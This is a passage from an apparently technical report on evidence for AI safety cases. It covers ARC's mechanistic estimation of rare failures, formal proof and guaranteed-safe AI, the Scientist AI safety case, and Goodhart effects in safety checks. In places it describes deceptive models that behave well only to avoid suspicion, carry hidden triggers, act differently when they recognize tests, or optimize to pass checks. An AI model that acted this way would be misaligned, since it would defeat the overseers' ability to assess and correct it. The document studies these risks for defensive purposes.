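The estimator receives the weights and an explanation of their structure, which can be about as long as the weights themselves. To keep the explanation from simply containing the answer, ARC tests the estimator on a random question from a large family and averages the error over the family.

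ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network reads 100 bits, a simple calculation from its weights gives an average output of 0, and 100 random inputs all give an output of 1. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimator would return $100/2^{100}$, which is practically zero, because the samples show the output for only 100 of the $2^{100}$ possible inputs. Its estimate would change only if it were given an explanation of why the network outputs 1.

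For most networks, sampling would give a much better estimate than a mechanistic estimator. But sampling goes wrong when a model behaves differently in tests, and a mechanistic estimator doesn't rely on the tests being representative. ARC doesn't let the estimator rely on samples for the parts of a network either, so it can't treat two neurons as correlated just because they were correlated on 100 inputs.

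ARC believes the principle because of a version of the no-coincidence idea. Suppose a simple calculation predicts an average output of 0.5, but sampling shows it is 0.49. If the difference is too large to be luck, something must cause it. Perhaps two parts of the network use the same inputs, which an explanation could include. Or perhaps only ten of the input bits matter, in which case the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations.

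This makes the principle plausible, but an explanation is useful only if somebody can find it. So ARC also proposes a stronger version, in which a program finds the explanation by following the network's training and takes no longer than the training did.

### Three one-in-a-million conditions

ARC illustrates the possible savings with a program that classifies a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million. If an analyst can tell from the structure of the model and the program that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

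$$10^{-6}\times 10^{-6}\times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$$

Observing the catastrophe directly would take about $10^{18}$ runs. By ARC's count, measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million, a million for each. That count is optimistic. A million runs have a 37% chance of containing no instance of a one-in-a-million condition, so there is about a 75% chance that at least one of the three measured frequencies will be zero, which would make the whole estimate zero. With 100 million runs per condition, each frequency would be accurate to about 10%, and the method would still take three billion times fewer runs than direct sampling.

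The independence assumption is much more fragile than the measurements. Suppose a shared cause, such as an unusual phrase, also makes all three conditions hold at once in one input in a billion. The true probability of a catastrophe is then about $10^{-9}$, and the estimate of $10^{-18}$ is too low by nine orders of magnitude. A regulator who required a failure rate below $10^{-12}$ would have accepted the system with an apparent millionfold margin, even though its real failure rate was 1,000 times the limit.

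The measurements would almost certainly miss the shared cause. It raises the frequency of each condition only from 1 in a million to 1.001 in a million, and three million runs have a 0.3% chance of including it. By the rule of three, ruling it out by testing would take about three billion clean runs. The alternative is to search the network for anything that connects the three conditions, so confidence in the estimate can't exceed confidence in that search.

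### How cumulant propagation works

ARC's most developed estimator, cumulant propagation, tracks such connections as it works through a network. Cumulants are numbers that summarize a probability distribution. A layer's first-order cumulants are its neurons' average values, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness and how three neurons vary together. For a bell curve, all cumulants above the second order are zero.

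The algorithm begins with the cumulants of the inputs, which are easy to write down if the inputs follow a standard bell curve. It then repeats two steps for each layer:

1. Each neuron adds up weighted outputs from the previous layer. If those outputs have averages $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the weights form the matrix $W$, the sums have averages $W\mu$ and covariances $W\Sigma W^{\top}$. This step is exact, and there are similar formulas for higher orders.
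2. Each neuron passes its sum through a nonlinear function such as ReLU. The algorithm replaces the function with an approximating polynomial and calculates the cumulants of the result, discarding those above a chosen order $K$.

The first-order cumulants at the last layer are the algorithm's estimates of the network's average outputs, which it computes without running the network on any input.

The second step introduces the error. Take two ReLU units whose inputs follow standard bell curves with correlation $\rho$. The covariance of their outputs is

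$$\frac{\rho}{4} + \frac{\rho^2}{4\pi} + \dots$$

and the version with $K=2$ keeps only the first term. In a random network 256 neurons wide, a typical correlation between two neurons is about $1/\sqrt{256}$, or 1/16, and the first term is then only 2% too low. If the two units read the same input, as in the earlier example where the average product was 0.5 instead of 0.159, $\rho$ is 1. The first term then makes the covariance 27% too low, and the estimated average product is 0.409.

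The method works well when neurons are only weakly related. Random weights nearly guarantee this in a wide network. Each sum in such a network combines so many small contributions that it nearly follows a bell curve. But training can create strong relationships between particular neurons, and the algorithm may discard the terms that describe them.

Tracking more cumulants improves accuracy, but the computation required rises steeply. A layer of 256 neurons has about 33,000 distinct second-order cumulants and 2.8 million third-order ones.

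### Results for wide random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on networks with random, untrained weights. Finite-width theory also deals with random networks, but it averages over many possible sets of weights. The paper's algorithm uses the weights of one network and averages over its inputs, as a safety claim about a particular model requires.

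Wu and colleagues proved two theorems for networks with a fixed number of layers. As the width $n$ grows, the basic algorithm matches sampling up to a constant factor. A version that stores the cumulants more compactly beats sampling by a factor proportional to $n$ when the required squared error is at most about $1/n^2$. The theorems cover polynomial nonlinearities but not ReLU, though Wu and colleagues expect the proofs to extend to it. The guaranteed error is an average over random weights, so the error on an individual network could be larger. Because the constants are unspecified, the theorems give no guarantee at any particular width.

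The evidence for ReLU networks of realistic width is experimental. Wu and colleagues ran networks 256 neurons wide on about 17 billion random inputs to find their true average outputs, then compared the algorithm with sampling that used the same number of arithmetic operations.

| Hidden layers | Mean squared error compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times smaller |
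| 8 | Larger when the algorithm tracks fourth-order cumulants |

These factors apply to squared errors, so with four layers the typical error was about 3 to 10 times smaller. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the programs often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had seriously optimized them for the hardware.

The main weakness is that the error grows with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows no faster than $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly follow this pattern. Doubling the depth would then multiply the squared error of a fourth-order estimate by 16 but leave the sampling error unchanged. Wu and colleagues don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep random networks, or on narrow ones when the required error is very small.

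### How rare an event the method can detect

The experiment more relevant to safety concerned rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a four-layer network with a threshold, so that each final unit returned 1 if its sum exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output was then the probability that a sum exceeded 3. They estimated it using third-order cumulants, which took about as much compute as running the network on 5,695 random inputs.

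With that many inputs, sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about one in 5,700. The algorithm had a relative error below 30% at probabilities 100 times smaller, or about 1.8 in a million. Sampling would have needed about six million runs to do as well, more than 1,000 times as many. The algorithm remained more accurate than the alternatives until the probability was about two in 100 million, nearly 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,700. For still rarer events, no method did much better than guessing zero.

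One alternative, the bell-curve approach from the forbidden-token example, did worse, mostly because it ignored the third-order and higher cumulants. A slight lopsidedness that barely affects the average can greatly change the probability far out in the tail.

The 30% is a typical error over many random networks, so the error for any one network could be larger. An assessor with only this record would want a margin well above 30%, but far smaller than the 1,500-fold difference that the choice of curve made to the forbidden-token estimate.

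Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, a developer could also train a network to lower its estimated failure rate. In principle, this could teach a network to avoid a disaster that never occurred in its training data. Wu and colleagues tried a simple version, in which a small network learned to imitate a larger random one. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

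### Evidence from trained networks

ARC's tests on language models are older and less encouraging. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes experiments from the previous year with Gabe Wu, who is not the Wu of the 2026 paper. They used small language models with one to four layers and prompts of independent random tokens. Each method estimated the probability that a chosen token, such as "tree", would get the highest score, the same kind of failure as in the forbidden-token claim. That probability ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, and each method had enough compute for about 100,000 runs.

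Hilton and Gabe Wu first modelled the scores with a bell curve, but it fit the tails poorly. Their best method based on the network's internals split the final layer's activity into two parts and treated them as independent. They could then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, which turned $N$ runs into $N^2$ artificial ones. This method did better than plain sampling.

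Importance sampling did even better. It draws prompts from a different distribution in which the event is more common, then corrects for the difference. For example, if the event occurs on 1% of the altered prompts, and each of those prompts is 10,000 times more likely than under the original distribution, the real probability is one in a million. The method doesn't require a theory of the network's structure, but it does require a way to find prompts that make the event likely. Hilton expects such methods to fail when a capable model misbehaves only in circumstances that testers can't convincingly imitate. The experiments didn't test that prediction, and they only partly tested structural methods, because the one they included used only the last layer.

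In November 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported partial results for trained networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the weights after that layer. Cumulant propagation is unsuitable even for this simple case, because after training the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. ARC instead describes the network with a polynomial and supplies its coefficients as part of the explanation. The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from those coefficients, which ARC could do efficiently only in some cases.

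ARC compares its results on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a procedure that updates the explanation every time training changes the weights, and ARC expects this step to be much harder. In a 2026 overview, one of its researchers acknowledged that ARC did not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use this kind of structure.

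ARC also ran a public contest in 2026 to improve the estimates for random networks. ARC explained in its announcement that good estimates for trained networks are hard to design "even for tiny models". The later rounds used deeper networks, where cumulant propagation is weakest. Phase 1 offered $50,000 in prizes and used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*). Phase 2 used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons and closed on October 17, 2026 (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*).

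Contestants could use any method, including sampling. Several of the best early entries appear to have used a trained network to correct the cumulant estimates. This may improve a score, but it breaks ARC's rule because it assumes that new networks resemble the ones the correcting network was trained on. A better score therefore doesn't necessarily bring ARC closer to a method that could be trusted on a deceptive model.

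### Matolcsi's objections and Christiano's replies

ARC recommends a critical series of posts by David Matolcsi, who worked there until January 2025 and left doubting that its plan could succeed. Paul Christiano, who returned in 2026 to lead ARC, has since answered some of Matolcsi's objections.

Matolcsi's main objection is that nobody has said which facts about a network need an explanation. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words occur together in its training data, and nothing in the weights could explain why they do. An estimator has to accept some such facts without explanation. But if it may also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a fact learned from data, it will miss a model that behaves well only to avoid suspicion. Requiring an explanation for every fact wouldn't work either. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon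 orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity causes both, and an algorithm that had to discover gravity to explain them could use up its compute before it reached anything dangerous.

Christiano replies that ARC now requires an explanation for anything that happens purely inside a computation, and lets only facts about the outside world come from data. For example, a good estimator should be able to work out, without playing any games, how much a chess program's chances of winning fall when it loses its queen. For the outside world, Christiano wants the simplest set of facts that implies the model's behaviour. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, whereas "this model always behaves well" is nearly as complicated as the model, so the estimator would have to derive it from something simpler.

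This is an improvement because it gives ARC a task at which it can clearly fail. If ARC's methods can't explain a trained network in a fully specified setting such as a chess game, ARC can't blame unexplainable facts about the world. But Christiano accepts that the change moves the difficulty to an earlier stage. ARC has not yet tested whether it can separate simple facts about the data from the workings of a model.

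Matolcsi also argues that even a perfect understanding of the weights would not give the failure rate in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves on prompts that are untrue, unkind and unnecessary, and that each property occurs in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three is $8\times10^{-12}$. But if 1% of the untrue prompts also have the other two properties, the probability is two in a million, 250,000 times higher. This correlation comes from how people write prompts, so the weights need not contain any trace of it.

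ARC is willing to measure such things by sampling because nobody has optimized the world to fool its observers, whereas training may have optimized a model to do so. That is a good reason to treat data and models differently, but it doesn't supply the missing number, because in this example a sample of 10,000 prompts would have only a 2% chance of including one with all three properties. Matolcsi reports that ARC aims only to know such probabilities as well as the model does, but also reports never working out exactly what that meant.

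The objection about estimates lost in noise concerns triggers that testers can't produce. A model might behave well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Testers can put random primes of the right size in their prompts, but the chance that any given one is a correct factor is below $10^{-300}$. Even an exact estimate of the failure rate would be so close to zero that training the model to reduce it would have no noticeable effect.

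Hilton suggests describing the inputs indirectly. For a similar trigger, an analyst could ask about "inputs that satisfy this condition" without being able to produce one, and an estimator that works from structure might still use the description. This would solve the problem if it worked, but the analyst would have to guess what kind of condition to describe.

Christiano puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals at about 10%. Those goals are to explain models trained on real data, automatically and efficiently, and to answer questions about their behaviour that sampling can't. The estimate assumes that ARC has to succeed before AI systems become better than its researchers at their work. Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is about as easy as training the network. If the approach is going to fail,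 Christiano sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

A 10% chance of success may well justify the research, since Christiano thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of losing control of AI. But with odds that low, a developer shouldn't plan a safety case that depends on these methods becoming available.

### What such an estimate can support today

The published results could support the claim that a particular untrained ReLU network, with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, exceeds a set threshold on fewer than ten in a million inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the algorithm's estimate were two in a million, the claimed limit would be five times the estimate, while the algorithm's typical error is about 30%. The claim would have no practical value, because untrained networks do nothing useful.

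For a trained language model, the current methods can't support any claim that a failure is rare. Direct testing is still better for the forbidden-token claim, and importance sampling has worked better for somewhat rarer failures.

A high estimate could still be useful. If a calculation from the weights suggests that a failure is more common than the developer thought, the developer can look for prompts that cause it, and a single example would confirm that the failure is possible. A low estimate can't be checked this way, because the developer would expect to find no examples whether the estimate was right or had missed a shared cause.

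A blind test with planted connections, like the one suggested for heuristic arguments in general, could show when low estimates deserve more trust. It would need a few hundred small networks with failure rates between one in 100,000 and one in ten million, which are high enough to measure by brute force. Half of the networks would have a planted shared cause. If the estimates were about as accurate for that half as for the rest, developers would have some evidence that the method can detect the kind of connection that made the $10^{-18}$ estimate so badly wrong.

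## When to ask for a proof, and what the proof then covers

ARC turned to heuristic arguments partly because it considers formal proof too strict a standard for explaining neural networks. Other researchers think only proof will ever be good enough.

### The case for proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof is the only guaranteed way to control an AI more intelligent than people. Such a system might manipulate the evidence about itself and find weaknesses that no human attacker would. But it can't prove a false statement or do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it is.

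One argument for requiring a proof of safety uses Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof exists that it has some safety property, there must be a way to violate that property, and a powerful enough adversary may find it.

This argument shows that a safe program has a proof of its safety, but not that anyone could write it down. If a network never outputs the forbidden token, a list of its answers to all $10^{94}$ twenty-token prompts would prove that, but no computer could produce the list. An assessor therefore can't conclude that a system is unsafe just because nobody has proved it safe.

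A more practical reason to ask for a proof is that checking one is much easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker for general mathematics that takes only 300 lines of code. People could let an untrusted AI write both a program and a proof that the program meets a specification, and trust only the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine chips that run only programs with such proofs.

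They expect those programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and AI tools would convert these into code. That conversion is probably the most speculative part of the plan.

A developer can also leave the network unchanged and pass its output through a small verified program. In the forbidden-token example, a filter of a few lines could delete the token from the output. It is easy to prove that the filter works, and the proof covers every prompt, including an attacker's. But if the token is forbidden because of its meaning, the network could output other words with the same meaning, and the filter would let them through.

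### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), to which Tegmark and Omohundro also contributed, makes a broader proposal. A guaranteed safe system has three components besides the AI. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

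Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component. The grades for world models range from having no model, through simulators nobody can interpret, to models derived from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the opinions of human judges to a complete account of everything people want. The lowest levels of verifier are ordinary tests. At level 6, the verifier would cover every input if it ran forever, and at level 8 it also shows how much remains uncovered after a limited time. Level 9 requires an upper limit on the probability of failure that is certain to be correct relative to the world model, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read.

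Strong guarantees require level 8 or higher, but when a proof is infeasible, the definition of guaranteed safe AI also accepts an estimated upper limit on the probability of harm, provided the estimate converges as the verifier does more computation. Some of the approximate methods in earlier sections might qualify if someone could prove that they converge.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that safety needs more than testing. They point out that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later reduced the rate to under 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for using theory but only weakly supports requiring proof, because structural engineers rely on approximate theory.

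The framework suits some tasks much better than others. In one of the paper's examples, an AI translates programs between programming languages. The specification is that the new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain security flaws, and the world model only has to cover the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. In another example, medical diagnosis, the world model would have to describe the human body.

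### Proving that small changes don't matter

Most proofs about neural networks concern robustness, meaning that no small change to a given input changes the network's answer. A verifier can prove this by calculating the range of possible outputs for each layer in turn.

Suppose a network has one input $x$ and two ReLU neurons, which compute $\max(x,0)$ and $\max(-x,0)$, and it outputs their sum. If $x$ can be anything from −1 to 1, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This short calculation proves that the output never exceeds 2 for any of the infinitely many inputs in that range.

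The true maximum is 1, because the two neurons are never active together. The calculation didn't find this maximum because it treated the neurons separately. If the safe limit were 1.5, the network would be safe, but this method couldn't prove it. Ignoring a connection between neurons can only make this method's range too wide, whereas it can make a heuristic estimate wrong in either direction. Like the engineers' safe theorem, the method errs on the safe side. But the excess width can build up across layers. If each of ten layers doubled the width of the range in this way, the final range would be about 1,000 times too wide.

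A verifier can get a tighter bound by splitting the problem into cases. When $x$ is negative only the second neuron is active, and when $x$ is positive only the first is, so the output is at most 1 in both cases. But every neuron that could be on or off may double the number of cases, and 300 such neurons could give $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$. Good verifiers avoid checking most of these cases. They can certify modest image classifiers against tiny changes to a picture, but they are still far from being able to certify large language models.

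### Compact proofs

Knowing how a network works can make a proof much shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on 151 very small one-layer transformers. Each network read four numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. About 17 million sequences are possible, few enough to check them all.

Gross and colleagues examined the weights and found that the networks attend far more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Each step up in size multiplies the attention by about 3.4. The researchers used this to write shorter proofs that a network gets at least a certain share of sequences right.

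| Method of proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers and assume the worst about each group | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second method works because a network of this design that gets certain simple sequences right must also get the more complicated ones right. It needs about four million times less computation than checking every sequence, but it proves only that at most 4.7% of answers are wrong, when the actual figure is 0.08%. Because that limit is nearly 60 times the real failure rate, the proof is little use for a claim about rare failures.

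Much of the lost accuracy comes from the same mistake as in the two-neuron example. If two parts of a calculation depend on the same number, a short proof may assume the worst value for each part separately, even when no single value is the worst for both. Gross and colleagues found a way to reduce this error. Without this technique, the last method in the table could prove an accuracy of only 35%.

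*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of how a network works, since an accurate and simple explanation should lead to a tight bound and a short proof. Gross and colleagues found tighter bounds for networks that matched their explanation more closely.

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, small leftover effects with no apparent pattern. Suppose a network contains 10,000 unexplained effects, each of which shifts the output up or down by 0.01. If they are random, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is about 1. But a proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless it can rule out that all the effects shift the output in the same direction. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. They suggest replacing proofs with heuristic arguments about typical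 cases, but this would give up the guarantee.

### Can a proof apply to the physical world?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that proofs are about symbols, and nobody has a complete symbolic model of the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to rule out internal programming faults in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. Proving that a new virus is harmless would seem to require simulating the human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell. Even with a perfect simulation, nobody could measure the starting state of a particular body in enough detail.

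Advocates reply that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without specifying the position of every molecule. Advocates also want to prove narrower claims than critics suppose. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which requires a model of the machine but not of the human body. Biologists would still have to decide which sequences to forbid.

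Another objection is that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics changes, as Ben Goertzel argues in a passage quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate within known limits, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those limits. This answer seems adequate for most machines.

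People are much harder to model than machines. *AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) argues that a world model used to veto an AI's outputs must cover human society as well as physics. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things people might do and proving safety for all of them. The guarantee then covers only what is on the list, but if the list includes everything a malicious user might do with an answer, the verifier will reject nearly every useful answer.

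The specification may also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harmful" advice from a chatbot would be hard to define, and note that other approaches to safety need a definition too. That is true, but a tester can recognize a harmful answer without a definition that covers every case in advance.

They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out a complicated plan against humanity, an accurate enough model of the world must be possible. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a verifier's model has to cover every route to disaster, whereas an attacker's only has to be accurate along one.

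### The premise that no proof supplies

Every guarantee about the world depends on the premise that the formal model matches it. Suppose a verifier proves that an agent stays safe for $n$ steps according to the model, and the chance that the model is wrong at each step is at most $\varepsilon$. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the real probability of staying safe is then at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

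If $\varepsilon$ is one in 10,000 and a task takes 1,000 steps, the proof guarantees safety with a probability of only about 90%. To guarantee fewer than one failure in a billion such tasks, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about one in a trillion. Establishing that by testing would take about three trillion steps without a model error, by the rule of three.

The proof can't supply $\varepsilon$, which has to come from experiments, approximate theory or expert judgement. An assessor should therefore examine the world model as a regulator examines a simulation, by asking how well it has been validated for this use.

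Even the filter for the forbidden token depends on a premise of this kind, that the computer runs the program as written. That premise is very good but not certain. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware.

### A worked case: Scientist AI

In July 2026 the nonprofit LawZero announced what it called a formal safety case in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the case. It concerns a proposed system, Scientist AI, whose central part is a Predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true.

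The training data would record most text as "this person claimed X", not as "X", so that the Predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Training would never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. A separate guardrail would use the Predictor's estimates to withhold any answer that seemed too likely to cause harm. The remaining worry is that training might happen to produce a Predictor that underestimates harm so consistently that the guardrail lets a disaster through.

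The main theorem limits the probability of this:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Bengio and colleagues sort randomly initialized Predictors into groups with similar losses and define $R_{\text{shell}}$ as the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most by which training can multiply a group's dangerous share. The proof takes a few lines. After training, the dangerous share of each group is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$, so the overall share can't be higher than that. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 1,000, the limit would be one in a million. If $C_{\text{bad}}$ were a billion, the limit would be 1, so the proof would not rule out any share of dangerous Predictors.

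Bengio and colleagues prove this inequality for every step of training. They also prove that the ideal Predictor, which applies Bayes' rule perfectly, doesn't favour one future over another that its starting assumptions treat as equivalent. The safety argument needs several further assumptions:

- Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss.
- Training doesn't greatly increase their share.
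- The data and starting assumptions are neutral, and software that nobody has yet fully designed can separate claims from facts.
- A system that used the ideal Predictor would be safe over its whole period of use, not just one answer at a time.
- The designers have chosen the right harmful events to guard against.

The theorem also measures danger by the ideal Predictor's judgement, not by what would happen. If the data doesn't reveal some hazard, a Predictor that causes it may not count as dangerous. The argument also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or malicious prompts.

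Bengio and colleagues use a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to illustrate why $R_{\text{shell}}$ should be small. To harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 messages to each, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$. They stress that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. A shared cause would invalidate this estimate, as it did ARC's figure of $10^{-18}$. If one Predictor in a million treated all flattery as harmless, and that flaw alone produced every error, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be at least one in a million.

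Nobody can compute either quantity in practice, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers could refute a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but finding none wouldn't confirm it. An assessor should therefore treat the whole argument as a non-rigorous derivation that contains a theorem. The theorem is still useful because it reduces a vague question about what training might produce to two quantities that people can argue about and partly test.

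### When AI systems write the proofs

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought that the hardest steps towards verified software were writing the code and proving it correct. People had done both for seL4, a small operating-system core, but only with enormous effort. AI systems have since proved many hard theorems, often with proofs that a computer can check. The effort of finding a proof is now much less of an obstacle for a precisely stated claim.

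Developers now have less excuse for not verifying the ordinary software around a model, including its filters, access controls and monitoring programs. A failed attempt at a proof is also more informative than it used to be. If a strong prover finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, the claim may be true only for reasons too complicated to state briefly, in which case no prover could find a short proof. Gross and colleagues suspect this is the case for structureless noise.

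Better provers don't by themselves improve the specification. Suppose a developer specifies only that a sorting program's output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI could prove that it does. The developer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help with specifications too, for example by finding cases where two proposed ones disagree, but people still have to decide which one they meant. Finding out whether a world model is accurate still takes experiments.

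ARIA, the British government research agency where Dalrymple worked when the framework appeared, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the programme as open for funding, with teams working on category theory (a branch of abstract mathematics), formal verification and integrating such systems into society.

### Choosing between proof and approximation

An assessor should decide for each sub-claim whether to ask for a proof. If a claim is entirely about a program that can be specified exactly, the assessor should ask for one. If it is about how often something happens in ordinary use, a test or an approximate derivation with a good margin can be enough. A claim about the physical world usually needs splitting, so that the developer proves the part about the machine and supports the rest with experiments.

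The hardest claims are those that must hold against an attacker but that nobody can prove about the network. An average-case estimate can't replace a proof for these claims. The developer should try to make the claim rest on something simpler than the network, such as a filter or a limit on what the network can control. If that isn't possible, the developer should restrict who can use the system.

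Suppose a developer claims that an AI which designs DNA sequences won't lead to the production of a dangerous pathogen. The AI sends its designs to a synthesizer that makes only sequences on an approved list.

| Sub-claim | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| The control program rejects every sequence that isn't on the list | Proof |
| Nobody can bypass the control program by tampering with the machine | Proof about the design, and physical attacks by independent testers |
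| No sequence on the list is dangerous, alone or combined with others | Experiments and expert review |
| The AI rarely proposes a dangerous sequence | Tests, or an approximate derivation if the required rate is too low to test |

If the first three sub-claims hold, the last matters little, so an error in the approximate derivation would do little harm. If the developer removed the list and relied on the AI's good behaviour, the whole case would depend on that derivation.

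## Checking the argument against an optimizer that exploits its errors

An approximation can be accurate for almost every network and input but badly wrong for a few. Those few seldom matter if nothing selects for them. But a search for cases that look safe will tend to find cases where the approximation overstates safety. The average error the developer measured beforehand is then a poor guide to the error in the case the assessor has to judge.

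Three kinds of search can exploit errors in the safety argument. In one, an outside attacker searches over inputs to a finished network by trying prompts or by calculating inputs from the weights.

Suppose a developer estimates the failure rate of every saved version of a model and releases the version with the lowest estimate. This procedure favours versions whose failure rate the estimate understates, even if nobody intends to deceive anyone. The effect is much stronger if the developer adds the estimate to the loss, because every training step then pushes the estimate down.

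Finally, the model itself may optimize for passing the check. Its success depends more on information about the check than on the number of attempts, so limiting attempts gives little protection. Some models already behave differently when they recognize a test.

### Choosing the best of a million

Suppose a check estimates a model's safety margin in points, and its errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of one point. The developer requires an estimated margin of three points. If the developer picks a single model without looking at the check's results, the check will overestimate that model's margin by more than three points about one time in 740. A margin of this size can be enough for a bridge, because the wind on a bridge doesn't depend on whether engineers overestimated its strength.

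Now suppose the developer runs the check on a million models, all with a true margin of zero. About 1,350 will pass. The developer then picks the model with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest error. The chance that all $N$ errors stay below $x$ standard deviations is $\Phi(x)^N$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the area under the bell curve below $x$. For a million models, the largest error averages about 4.9 standard deviations, so the chosen model will seem to have a margin of nearly five points.

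The result depends heavily on the shape of the error distribution. This table gives the typical largest error, in standard deviations.

| Distribution of errors | 1,000 candidates | 1 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded, with all values equally likely | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Bell curve | 3.2 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| Laplace | 4.8 | 9.7 | 14.6 |
| Power law, where the chance of an error above $x$ falls as $1/x^3$ | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

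If the errors have a known limit, a margin larger than that limit is safe for any number of candidates. If they follow a bell curve, raising the margin from 3σ to about 6σ restores the original risk of one in 740 for a million candidates. If they follow a power law, no practical margin is enough. A developer who has compared 1,000 estimates with measured values has seen errors only about as large as those in the first column, and has to guess how likely larger errors are.

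The candidates may also share part of their error, and a million slight variants of one network probably share most of it. If three quarters of the variance is common to all of them, selection can exploit only the rest, and the best of a million gains about 2.4σ instead of 4.9σ. The margin still has to cover the shared part as an ordinary error.

### When selecting on a flawed check still helps

Real candidates differ in how safe they are, so a high estimate partly reflects real safety. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out how much when the error may depend on the true value. Let the true margin have variance $a$, the error variance $b$, and the two together covariance $c$. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, a candidate with a high estimate $M$ has an expected true margin of

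$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,M$$

If the two variances are equal and the error is independent of the true margin, selection produces safer models, but only half of their apparent margin is real.

A higher estimated margin can mean a lower true margin if the errors overstate safety most for the least safe models. With $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$, each extra point of estimated margin means a quarter of a point less true margin. A model that hides its faults from the check would produce this pattern, because it would be both less safe and more overrated.

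Heavy-tailed errors can also remove the benefit of selection. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are independent of true quality and have much heavier tails, increasingly strict selection eventually picks candidates that are no better on average than unselected ones, because nearly all the top scores come from huge errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports that with power-law errors, the measure can even become negatively correlated with the goal.

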